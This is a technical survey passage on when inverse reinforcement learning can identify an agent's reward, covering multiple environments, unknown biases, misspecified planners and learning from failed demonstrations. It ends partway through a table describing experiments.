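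This argument assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If an agent is instead rewarded for the arrival itself, whichever action brought it there, its reward depends on the next state. After the rewiring, that reward is 1 for "stay" in state 1 and 0 for "move", so the agent behaves just as it would under the staying reward. Cao and colleagues note that Ng, Harada and Russell's result covers this case. Shaping that uses the actual next state preserves the best policies under any transitions, so no rewiring can reveal the shaping, though a change of discount factor can. The results below all exclude rewards that depend on the next state.

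### If the experimenter can build any environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study an observer who chooses the agent's environments, like a psychologist who rebuilds a mouse's maze between trials. The agent acts optimally, and its reward depends only on the state. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about that reward into two kinds.

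Representational unidentifiability is the kind that no experiment can remove. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the best policies the same in every environment, and Amin and Singh prove that no other change does. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states differ only in scale and offset. Amin and Singh therefore rescale every reward to run from 0 to 1. They also treat the constant reward as a case of representational unidentifiability, since it is consistent with any behaviour, and they require a correct answer only when the true reward isn't constant.

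Experimental unidentifiability is the part of the ambiguity about rewards that comes from the choice of environment. In one example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on the way. Moving the walls can help distinguish these cases. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns that y is rewarding and something about how its reward compares with that of x.

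In the two-state environment with a state-only reward, an optimal expert showed only that state 2 is at least as good as state 1. By this standard, that is enough to identify the reward if it isn't constant, because every reward that favours state 2 becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. With three or more states, the observer also has to learn where the rewards of the other states lie between the lowest and the highest.

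When the experimenter can choose any transitions, Amin and Singh find all of these values in two stages:

1. The experimenter pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to the partner state, so its choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once and halve the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
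2. The best and worst states become traps that the agent can't leave. In every other state, one action keeps the agent there, while the other is a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent gambles, the state is worth no more than the gamble. The experimenter then raises α or lowers it, halving the range of possible values each time.

The second stage also runs for all states at once, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and precision ε. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough (10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles). Amin and Singh don't think a real experimenter has this much control. I read the result mainly as a proof that the ambiguity comes from using a single environment, not from inverse reinforcement learning itself.

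### Two environments for a noisy expert

A noisy expert's choices reveal how much the actions differ in value, so the reward can be identified from far fewer environments. Cao and colleagues show that two are often enough. With one environment, their Theorem 1 leaves one free number per state, the value function v. A second environment adds another unknown value function, but the same reward has to fit the policies in both.

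Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give a helpful way to see when this works. A change to the reward escapes notice only if it amounts to shaping in both environments. There must be potentials Φ and Ψ such that, for every state and action,

γ₁E₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) = γ₂E₂[Ψ(s′)] − Ψ(s),

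where E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in the first and second environment. Constant potentials always satisfy this. If no others do, Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing. Their Theorem 2 says that either no reward fits both policies, or the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

The environments may differ only in their discount factors, as when a patient and an impatient agent want the same things. In the two-state environment this case takes a few lines to prove. Let two rewards both fit the two agents' behaviour, and let D(s, a) be the difference between them. Theorem 1 implies that, for some functions v and w,

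D(s, a) = v(s) − γ₁v(s′) = w(s) − γ₂w(s′).

For "stay", s′ = s, so (1 − γ₁)v(s) = (1 − γ₂)w(s) in both states. Thus w is a fixed multiple of v. For "move" in state 1, v(1) − γ₁v(2) = w(1) − γ₂w(2). Subtracting the "stay" equation for state 1 leaves

γ₁[v(1) − v(2)] = γ₂[w(1) − w(2)].

Replacing w by its multiple of v and clearing the fraction gives

(γ₁ − γ₂)[v(1) − v(2)] = 0.

The discount factors differ, so v(1) = v(2). Hence v is constant, and so is D.

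For example, if the second agent has γ = 0.25 and λ = 1, it leaves state 1 with probability 0.54 under the staying reward and 0.67 under the arriving reward, whereas at γ = 0.5 both probabilities were 0.59. An optimal expert would not have helped distinguish the rewards, because under both it goes to state 2 and stays there for any discount factor above zero.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, giving their method the exact policies. With only the policy for γ = 0.95, the method found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, with errors about a tenth as large.

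When the policies are estimated, the two environments need to differ substantially. Solving for v(1) − v(2) in the example means dividing by γ₁ − γ₂, which is 0.25 for discount factors of 0.5 and 0.25, but only 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.49. In the second case, small errors in the measured frequencies become large errors in the reward.

### Checking a pair of environments in advance

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a check that a computer can run before anyone collects data. For each action a, they write the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1,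 where n is the number of states. There are 2n unknown values, and the constant always leaves one degree of freedom.

For the original and the rewired two-state environments, with γ = 0.5 in both, the matrix is:

| State and action | v(1) | v(2) | w(1) | w(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1, move | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, move | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

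Its rank is 3, or 2 × 2 − 1, so rewiring one state is enough to separate the two candidates and also to identify the whole reward.

If the observer knows the transitions only approximately, a tiny error in them can raise the computed rank and make it misleading. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a safety margin that grows with the error in the transition matrices.

If only the discount factor changes, their condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. The environment that alternates between day and night whatever the agent does fails both tests. More generally, Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of experts if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that neither the agent nor the rest of the state affects. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment.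 In any climate, adding a bonus for rainy days to a farmer's reward raises the return of every policy equally, so it never affects what she plants. This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as she can't control the weather, but we can't infer from her past choices how much she would pay to change it.

In their experiments on 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the number required. They also recovered the reward in a 100-square grid from two experts, one whose moves went astray with probability 0.4 and one with probability 0.2.

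Adding wind to the grid as an exogenous variable made the reward unidentifiable. Each additional expert in a different wind narrowed down the possible rewards, but experts beyond the fourth added nothing. Any reward that fitted all four experts still gave the best policy under new wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for this weaker goal of finding a reward that works in a new environment. Adding the new environment to the stacked matrix must raise its rank by exactly n, the number of unknown values the environment introduces, which means that an expert there would reveal nothing further about the reward.

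In one model, a firm decides how much to invest, and its productivity varies regardless of that decision. Two experts facing different volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The fitted reward still passed the test for predicting behaviour at a much higher volatility. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: output, remaining capital and investment. This assumption made the weights exactly identifiable because it rules out arbitrary bonuses for high productivity. As with the anchor actions in economics, the extra information came from an assumption about the reward.

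### Choosing environments when demonstrations are expensive

Most experimenters can alter an environment only in certain ways and can collect only a few demonstrations. Amin and Singh propose choosing each new environment by how much it would shrink the feasible reward set if the agent gave the least helpful response. This greedy method doesn't plan ahead, but the disadvantage is limited because delaying an experiment never increases the number of rewards it rules out. If the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in n experiments, the greedy method comes within ε of that reduction in at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the initial volume of the set.

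The experiments used 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter could place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The error reported is the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings left an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so random mazes left it unclear which squares had them. These results are for an observer who sees the agent's whole policy in every maze.

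In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose environments by how much return would be lost there because the reward is still uncertain. Their method samples rewards that fit the demonstrations so far. For each candidate environment, it finds the policy that does best on average across these samples and calculates how much less return that policy gets than one chosen knowing the reward. The expert then gives a demonstration in the environment where this loss is largest. The loss is zero in an unsolvable maze, because knowing the reward wouldn't help there, and uncertainty about squares that no good policy would visit doesn't add to it.

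In a maze with three goals and some lava, this method located all three goals and most of the lava after three rounds of two demonstrations each. Repeated demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Placing obstacles at random also did not reveal all the goals, and sometimes made the maze unsolvable.

For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted adversarial IRL so that all environments share one reward term g, while each has its own shaping term h. They compared several methods on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, changing the robots' bodies and gravity between environments. Every method had 50 demonstrations. The scores below come from test environments in which the expert had never appeared, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the expert:

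| Method and source of demonstrations | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| IRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| IRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Learning from several environments clearly helped with the robots. The evidence for choosing those environments carefully is weaker. Careful choice helped in the maze and probably with Swimmer, but on Hopper and HalfCheetah random choice did about as well. On Swimmer, the cloned policy needed no adjustment when the body or gravity changed, and it beat every method that inferred a reward, which is a reason not to infer one by default.

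### When the environment is another player

In a game, each player is part of the other's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers and a poacher. The follower is a noisy expert, and the leader wants to learn the follower's reward to choose a better strategy.

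Suppose the rangers divide their patrols evenly between north and south. One possible poacher doesn't care about patrols. Another gets a reward of 1 for hunting where the rangers are absent and −1 for hunting where they are present. The second expects a reward of 0 in either place, so both poachers hunt in each place half the time, and we couldn't tell them apart even after watching them for years. If all patrols move north, the first poacher still hunts equally in both places, while the second goes south 88% of the time (with λ = 1).

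A different patrol schedule solves the problem here, but Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed leader strategy is informative enough. If the leader keeps to one strategy in such games, no method can guarantee more than a 50% chance of bringing its loss below a certain level, even with unlimited data, so the leader has to vary its strategy. They give a method that chooses informative strategies as it goes, assuming that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. After K interactions, the leader's loss is at most of order d/√K, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method can do better than order √(d/K) in the worst case. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many interactions. The two bounds differ by a factor of √d, so there may still be room for improvement when there are many features.

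The guarantee is about the leader's return, so the inferred reward can be wrong wherever the error doesn't affect the leader's best strategy. The theory covers repeated games whose state doesn't change, which are much simpler than most of the settings above.

### The agent has to stay the same

All these results assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment and turns it into behaviour by the same rule. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one agent in a changing environment could replace several experts, for example in finance, where conditions change constantly. But an investor's tastes may change along with the market. Using two people with different discount factors has a similar problem, because people who differ in patience may well differ in what they want. The observer also has to know both discount factors.

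We can sometimes tell from the data that the assumption of the same reward and the same amount of noise in every environment is false. With 100 states and 10 actions, two experts supply 1,000 equations for 200 unknown values. If the reward or the amount of noise differs between the environments, these equations will usually have no solution.

But this check can fail when the agent doesn't know that its environment has changed. Suppose someone rewires state 1 and an agent with the staying reward doesn't notice. It still chooses "move" in state 1 59% of the time and "stay" in state 2 79% of the time. The reward log π fits these frequencies perfectly in both environments, but it gives the agent no interest in being in state 2. Since the two environments identify the reward up to a constant, the observer would confidently report log π, even though the agent wants to be in state 2. To avoid this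 mistake, the observer would have to know that the agent was still planning for the old environment.

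## An agent whose biases are unknown

An agent that still plans for an old environment has one specific bias, but people have many, and an observer rarely knows which of them affected a given choice. Economists and IRL researchers mostly avoid the problem by assuming, as Rawat and Rust put it, that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption, so the observer has to infer the agent's biases along with its reward.

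An agent can be described by a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer knows the policy and the environment exactly, and has to split the policy into a reward and a planner.

### Any reward fits any policy

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy.

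In the two-state environment, the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there. Each row below explains this behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | 1, stay | 1, move | 2, stay | 2, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (same policy for any reward) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy (highest immediate reward) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy (lowest immediate reward) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rational (highest return) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
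| Anti-rational (lowest return) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The indifferent agent wants nothing, the greedy agent wants to do exactly what it does, and the anti-greedy agent wants to do anything else but always fails. The last two rows use the staying reward and its negative. When the observer knew that the expert was optimal, the behaviour showed that staying in state 2 was no worse than leaving it. Without an assumption about the planner, the observer can't infer even that.

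A policy's regret is how much less return it earns than the best policy for the same reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which states that whatever policy a helper follows on the agent's behalf, some reward gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

To see why, take the reward with the largest possible gap between its best and worst policies. Negating that reward swaps its best and worst policies. The helper's regrets under the two rewards therefore add up to the gap, so at least one is half the gap or more. The staying reward and its negative show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. From state 1, a helper that goes to state 2 and stays there has a regret of 0 under the staying reward and 1 under its negative. A helper that tosses a coin to choose between doing this and staying in state 1 forever has a regret of 0.5 under both.

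The bound describes the worst case. It doesn't imply that a helper will usually do badly, only that behaviour alone can't rule it out.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

One response is to reject the anti-rational agent as far-fetched and prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object.

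For any planner-reward pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. This takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy is also easy to turn into a degenerate pair. The greedy pair, for example, adds a function that returns 1 when an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, plus a loop that picks the action with the largest value. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one.

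The existence of a planner for every reward, the fit of the three degenerate pairs and the regret bound are theorems. The complexity results are also proved, but only relative to a constant c, the most that any of these conversions adds to a program's length. They are informative only if the programming language is "reasonable", meaning that c is small. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. For example, one could design a language in which the true pair is written "0" and every other pair needs a very long program.

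The result is compatible with a prior that strongly favours the rational agent over the anti-rational one, even if c is small. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But those odds would come from the choice of language, and no observation could change them, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

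Armstrong and Mindermann's remaining claim is an informal conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a realistic planner has to specify biases in great detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such differences. They also argue that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and between individuals, so a reasonable pair contains information that isn't in the policy. And people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

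This is suggestive but much weaker than a proof. A preference for simplicity does not identify the reward in either case, because it favours the wrong explanation if the conjecture is true and leaves the reasonable pair roughly tied with the degenerate ones if the conjecture is false.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex also fails, because a degenerate explanation can be indifferent in some states and greedy in others, in whatever proportion meets that requirement.

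### Why more environments need not help

A second environment separated the staying reward from the arriving reward because the observer knew how the agent planned in both. Without that knowledge, the agent's combined behaviour across all environments is one larger policy, and the first theorem applies to it again.

Some degenerate pairs fail in the rewired environment. There, "stay" leads from state 1 to state 2, so a rational agent with the staying reward chooses it. The greedy agent in the table would still choose "move", unless its reward were allowed to depend on the environment. But the anti-rational agent with the negative staying reward also switches to "stay", because that leads to the lowest return. The indifferent planner fits too, because it can output whatever the observer saw in each environment.

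The shortest way to produce the indifferent planner's behaviour across environments may be to calculate the best route to state 2 and stay there, rather than to list a behaviour for each environment. The planner can contain this calculation and still receive a reward of zero. In effect, what we would call the agent's goal is then part of the planner, and the behaviour can't show whether it belongs there or in the reward.

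### Assuming when people are rational

People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or as approximately rational behaviour. The exponential rule for a noisy expert is a strong normative assumption.

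Suppose the observer makes only the weaker assumption that the agent acts well once it is in state 2. Staying there must then be one of its best actions, which rules out the anti-greedy and anti-rational rows of the table. The indifferent agent remains possible because all its actions are equally good, and the greedy agent remains possible because its reward favours whatever it does. Excluding these two requires a further assumption, for instance that the agent cares about something other than its own actions.

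Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions may also help identify its reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. She calls his bet, and this action is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and have inferred from his confidence that he holds the tens.

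If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code adds evidence only if a variable named "probability of winning" represents what its name suggests, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. In practice, we would settle the question by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but that inference again assumes that she then acts sensibly on what she wants.

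### Learning the planner from known rewards

An observer who knows what an agent wants in some tasks can learn how it plans from its behaviour in them. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated demonstrators in small grids. They trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's policy from a known reward. To infer the reward behind a new policy, they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the new one.

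Shah and colleagues compared their method with the same network trained on an optimal demonstrator, or on a Boltzmann-rational one, which errs according to the exponential rule. This separates the benefit of learning the right planner from the error introduced by approximating it with a network. Learning the planner generally did better than assuming the wrong one. Their second method, which learns without known rewards and starts from a nearly rational planner, also did better. They suggest that assuming optimality can still work if a biased demonstrator eventually reaches the place with the highest reward, because this shows the observer where the highest reward is.

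In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. The training tasks include both demonstrations and states labelled with their rewards. On the benchmark from Shah and colleagues, this approach matched or beat the earlier method for every type of demonstrator.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a target, but the demonstrations showed only a gesture towards the target. Policies trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the target and 0 means getting no closer to it. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and three standard imitation methods scored 0 or less. But the method needed a lot of data. When the demonstrations circled a wrong position, the score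 on the same kind of task fell from 0.78 to 0.02 as the training set shrank from 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each to 80 tasks with 100 each. Some inferred rewards were also too high in states the labels didn't cover, and the robot learned to exploit these errors.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, their method converges to the average of the rewards that could explain the observed behaviour, weighted by their probability. The proof assumes, among other things, that the network can represent this average and that training finds it. This is the best possible use of the evidence, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. If agents with the staying reward and agents with the arriving reward were equally common in training and behaved identically, the method would return a reward halfway between the two. If rational agents with the staying reward and anti-rational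 agents with its negative were equally common, it would return zero.

These methods avoid the impossibility result by using training tasks with known rewards. They also assume that people plan in the new task as they did in the training tasks. The programmer of a simulated robot writes its reward and can guarantee both conditions. An experimenter who tells volunteers to fetch a red block has to assume that they want to fetch it, and their biases in that task may be weak evidence of how they choose a pension.

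### Modelling a particular bias

Another approach is to write a known bias into the planner. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days over £100 in 30. Exponential discounting can't produce both choices if the value of money stays the same, since each extra day reduces value by the same proportion, but hyperbolic discounting can. If a payment after t days is worth 1/(1 + 0.2t) of its face value, £110 tomorrow is worth about £92 today, while £110 in 31 days is worth about £15.30 and £100 in 30 days about £14.30. An observer who knows that the person discounts this way doesn't need to conclude that their wishes changed.

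*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions models of hyperbolic discounting by Evans and colleagues and of attitudes to risk by Singh and colleagues. The evidence for these biases comes from psychology experiments, which also rest on normative assumptions, such as that participants prefer more money to less. A list of known biases also can't cover undiscovered ones.

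Even a correct model of the agent's bias may not be enough to identify its reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for agents who discount hyperbolically or in other non-exponential ways, IRL generally can't recover enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

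In most applications, the observer has partial knowledge of the planner. The observer assumes something like a noisy expert, and the real agent differs slightly from that model.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which differences between the assumed and actual agent are harmless. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent can still infer a reward with the right optimal policies if the actual agent gives every action some probability and takes the best actions most often. The exact frequencies don't matter, because the observer correctly takes the most frequent actions to be the best.

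The agent's biases do matter if the observer wants to rank all the policies correctly, not just find the best one. Suppose an agent with the staying reward moves out of state 1 90% of the time and stays in state 2 60% of the time. An observer who assumes the exponential rule with λ = 1 infers action gaps of 2.2 and 0.4, but the true gaps are 0.5 and 1.5. The observer still identifies the best policy but wrongly concludes that staying in state 1 is a worse mistake than leaving state 2. For the full ranking, the only harmless error is a wrong noise level, which multiplies all the gaps by the same number. The same is true of the entropy-regularised expert.

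An observer who assumes the agent is a perfect expert treats every action it takes as optimal, and so cannot allow for mistakes. If the agent left state 2 even once, the observer would conclude that leaving is as good as staying.

Errors about the environment can be worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and 0.5 means the rankings are more or less unrelated. They prove that if the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. This holds for all the standard models of the agent in any environment where actions make a difference.

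The reason is potential shaping, which cancels only at the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose an optimal expert with the staying reward discounts at 0.5, and the observer assumes 0.51. One reward function that fits gives 0 for staying in state 1, −0.51 for moving to state 2, 0.495 for staying there and 1 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.51, going from state 1 to state 2 and staying there returns about 0.005, which beats the 0 from never moving. With the true factor of 0.5, it returns −0.015, so an agent that plans with this reward never moves to state 2 and leaves at once if it starts there.

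An observer's mistake about the transition probabilities has a similar effect if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose an action lands the agent on the left with probability 0.49 and on the right otherwise, but the observer believes the probability of left is 0.5. Adding a reward of 100 for landing on the left and −100 for landing on the right does not change the behaviour the observer predicts, because the observer calculates the average added reward as zero when it is actually −2.

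Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the policy itself can reverse the inferred preferences when an agent is nearly indifferent, because it then chooses its options almost equally often. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve this, since shaping can make the rewards large without strengthening the preferences.

These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to defeat a guarantee, however rare such pairs are. The discounting example required the observer to pick an odd reward when the plain staying reward also fitted. With a noisy expert and a known λ, the gaps have a fixed size, and the odd reward would need values of around 100 or 200 to do the same damage, which the observer might reject as implausible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could rescue some of the guarantees, provided the true reward is among those that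 remain. They also report that Chan and colleagues, who tested many models from behavioural psychology, found that wrong models led to large errors but that the errors shrank as the models improved. This gives some reason to think better models of people are worth having, even without a guarantee.

### Does it help if the agent admits a mistake?

Suppose the agent leaves state 2 and then says, "That was a mistake." The remark is also behaviour, so the observer needs a planner for it too before using it as evidence about the reward. If we add "say it was a mistake" to the available actions, the first theorem applies to the enlarged policy. The agent may have the staying reward and be reporting honestly, or it may enjoy leaving state 2 and be embarrassed to admit it.

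The label can still be useful, because it may be safer to assume that an agent is honest about its mistakes than that it is good at avoiding them. If the agent is honest in calling its move out of state 2 a mistake, leaving was worse than staying. This excludes the anti-greedy and anti-rational agents, and the indifferent agent, for whom nothing is a mistake. It doesn't exclude the greedy agent or distinguish the staying reward from the arriving reward, since leaving state 2 is a mistake under both. The same applies when someone else labels a demonstration a failure, except that the observer then has to model that person's knowledge and attention.

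Honest answers aren't enough if people don't know their own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people overlooked their own biases and in which the order of the questions changed the values they reported. In another study they cite, Slovic and Tversky asked people to choose between gambles, then argued that one choice was the rational one. Some participants changed their minds, so whether their first choice counted as a mistake depended on when they were asked.

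## Demonstrations labelled as failures

A demonstration may be labelled a failure because the demonstrator wanted the opposite outcome, wanted the right outcome but fell short, or did something forbidden along the way. Each reason rules out different rewards, so an observer has to decide what "failure" means before learning from the demonstration.

### Three meanings of failure

Suppose an agent in the two-state environment starts in state 2, moves to state 1 and stays there forever, and someone labels this a failure. The demonstrations of an optimal expert, who goes to state 2 and stays, are consistent with at least three reward functions: the staying reward, the arriving reward, and the staying reward plus a penalty of 1 for leaving state 2.

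If the failing agent was pursuing the opposite of the true reward, no other behaviour from state 2 can have a lower return under the true reward than the failed trajectory. That trajectory returns 0 under the staying reward and −2 under the arriving reward, the lowest possible return in each case. Under the reward with the fine, it returns −1, but an agent that kept going back to state 2 to incur the fine again would get −1.33, which rules out this third candidate.

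If the agent wanted the same thing as the expert but fell short, we learn only that it could have done better, for instance by staying in state 2, which is true under all three candidate reward functions.

If the agent broke a rule against leaving state 2, it's natural to conclude that leaving has a negative reward. That would rule out the staying reward, which gives 0 for leaving.

| Meaning of "failure" | Staying reward | Arriving reward | Staying reward with fine |
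|---|---|---|---|
| Pursued the opposite reward | fits | fits | ruled out |
| Same goal, fell short | fits | fits | fits |
| Took a forbidden step | ruled out | fits | fits |

The last row separates the staying reward from the arriving reward. No amount of expert data from this environment could do this, because the expert's choices depend only on differences in return, while a ban concerns the reward for a single step. But the observer has to know which step broke the rule. An observer who thought the offence was staying in state 1 would give that action a negative reward, and none of the three candidates would fit. If the observer instead treats the ban as a rule outside the reward, the label gives no information about the reward.

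Misreading what a failure label means can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. Suppose an agent wastes one step in state 1, then moves to state 2 and stays there, and someone labels this a failure because it was slow. An observer who takes the label to mean that the agent was pursuing the opposite reward will conclude that staying is the worst thing to do in state 2, although the expert shows that it is the best. Only rewards under which all behaviour is equally good fit both conclusions.

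### Attempts that fell short

*Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011), an early robotics paper on the second kind of failure, considers a person who tries to show a robot a task and never manages it. A longer account, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012), points out that successful demonstrations of difficult skills such as unicycle riding are hard to obtain, because someone has to master the skill first.

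The "donut" method uses a person's failed attempts as clues to where success lies. The robot should try movements close to the failed attempts without repeating them exactly, and search more widely where the attempts varied more. The donut is a probability distribution over the robot's movements, made by subtracting one bell curve from another with the same centre, so that the average failed movement becomes unlikely and the movements in a ring around it become likely. In one task, the robot had to make a foam block stand on its end, starting from two failed attempts by a person.

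Grollman and Billard's method does not infer a reward. They conclude that failures contain usable information, but that the robot will probably need further help from the user with more complicated movements.

### Towards successes, away from failures

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends maximum-entropy IRL to learn from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the robot is next to an obstacle. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the learned policy must match the feature counts of the successful demonstrations, meaning how often each feature occurs in them on average. The method adds a bonus for feature counts that differ from those of the failures.

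They first tried requiring each count to differ from the failures' count by some margin, but this made the optimisation hard to solve. In the version they settled on, each feature has two weights, w_S from the successes and w_F from the failures, and the reward uses their sum. The two weights follow different rules:

w_S ← w_S − α(learner's count − successes' count)

w_F = (learner's count − failures' count) / λ

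Here α is a step size, and λ, which is not the noise level from earlier, controls how much the failures matter. The method begins with random values for w_S and zero for w_F, then repeats these steps:

1. Add the two sets of weights to get a reward, and compute the noisy expert's policy for it.
2. Compute that policy's feature counts, once from the starting states of the successes and once from those of the failures.
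3. Move w_S a small step and set w_F to its new value.
4. Multiply λ by a constant below 1, unless it has already reached a chosen minimum.

In three-step episodes that start in state 1 of the two-state environment, a single feature counts how often the agent stays in state 2. The success "move, stay, stay" has a count of 2, and the failure "stay, stay, stay" has a count of 0. If the learner currently averages a count of 1 and α is 0.1, w_S rises by 0.1. The value of w_F is 0.01 when λ is 100 and 1 when λ is 1.

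The rule for w_F pushes the learner further in whatever direction it already differs from the failures. A large starting λ makes this push negligible at first, so the successes set the initial direction. Shiarlis and colleagues say they decrease λ gradually for stability, since w_F can jump from one round to the next while w_S changes slowly. The rule also works for failures that were partly right. If successes and failures have similar counts for some feature, a learner that imitates the successes will differ little from the failures on it, and w_F for that feature will be small.

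The method can only settle once w_S stops changing, which happens when the learner's counts match those of the successes. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL requires only this match, so if both kinds of demonstration use the same features, the final combined weights would also be a solution without the failures. The failures can affect which solution the method reaches when the successes allow several, and how far it has got when someone stops it, but they can't make it settle on a reward that the successes exclude.

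### What the experiments measured

Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. They wrote one reward for the successful agent and another for the failing agent, in three combinations:

| Scenario | Successful agent's reward | Failing agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle |
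| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle, reach the target |
| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle |

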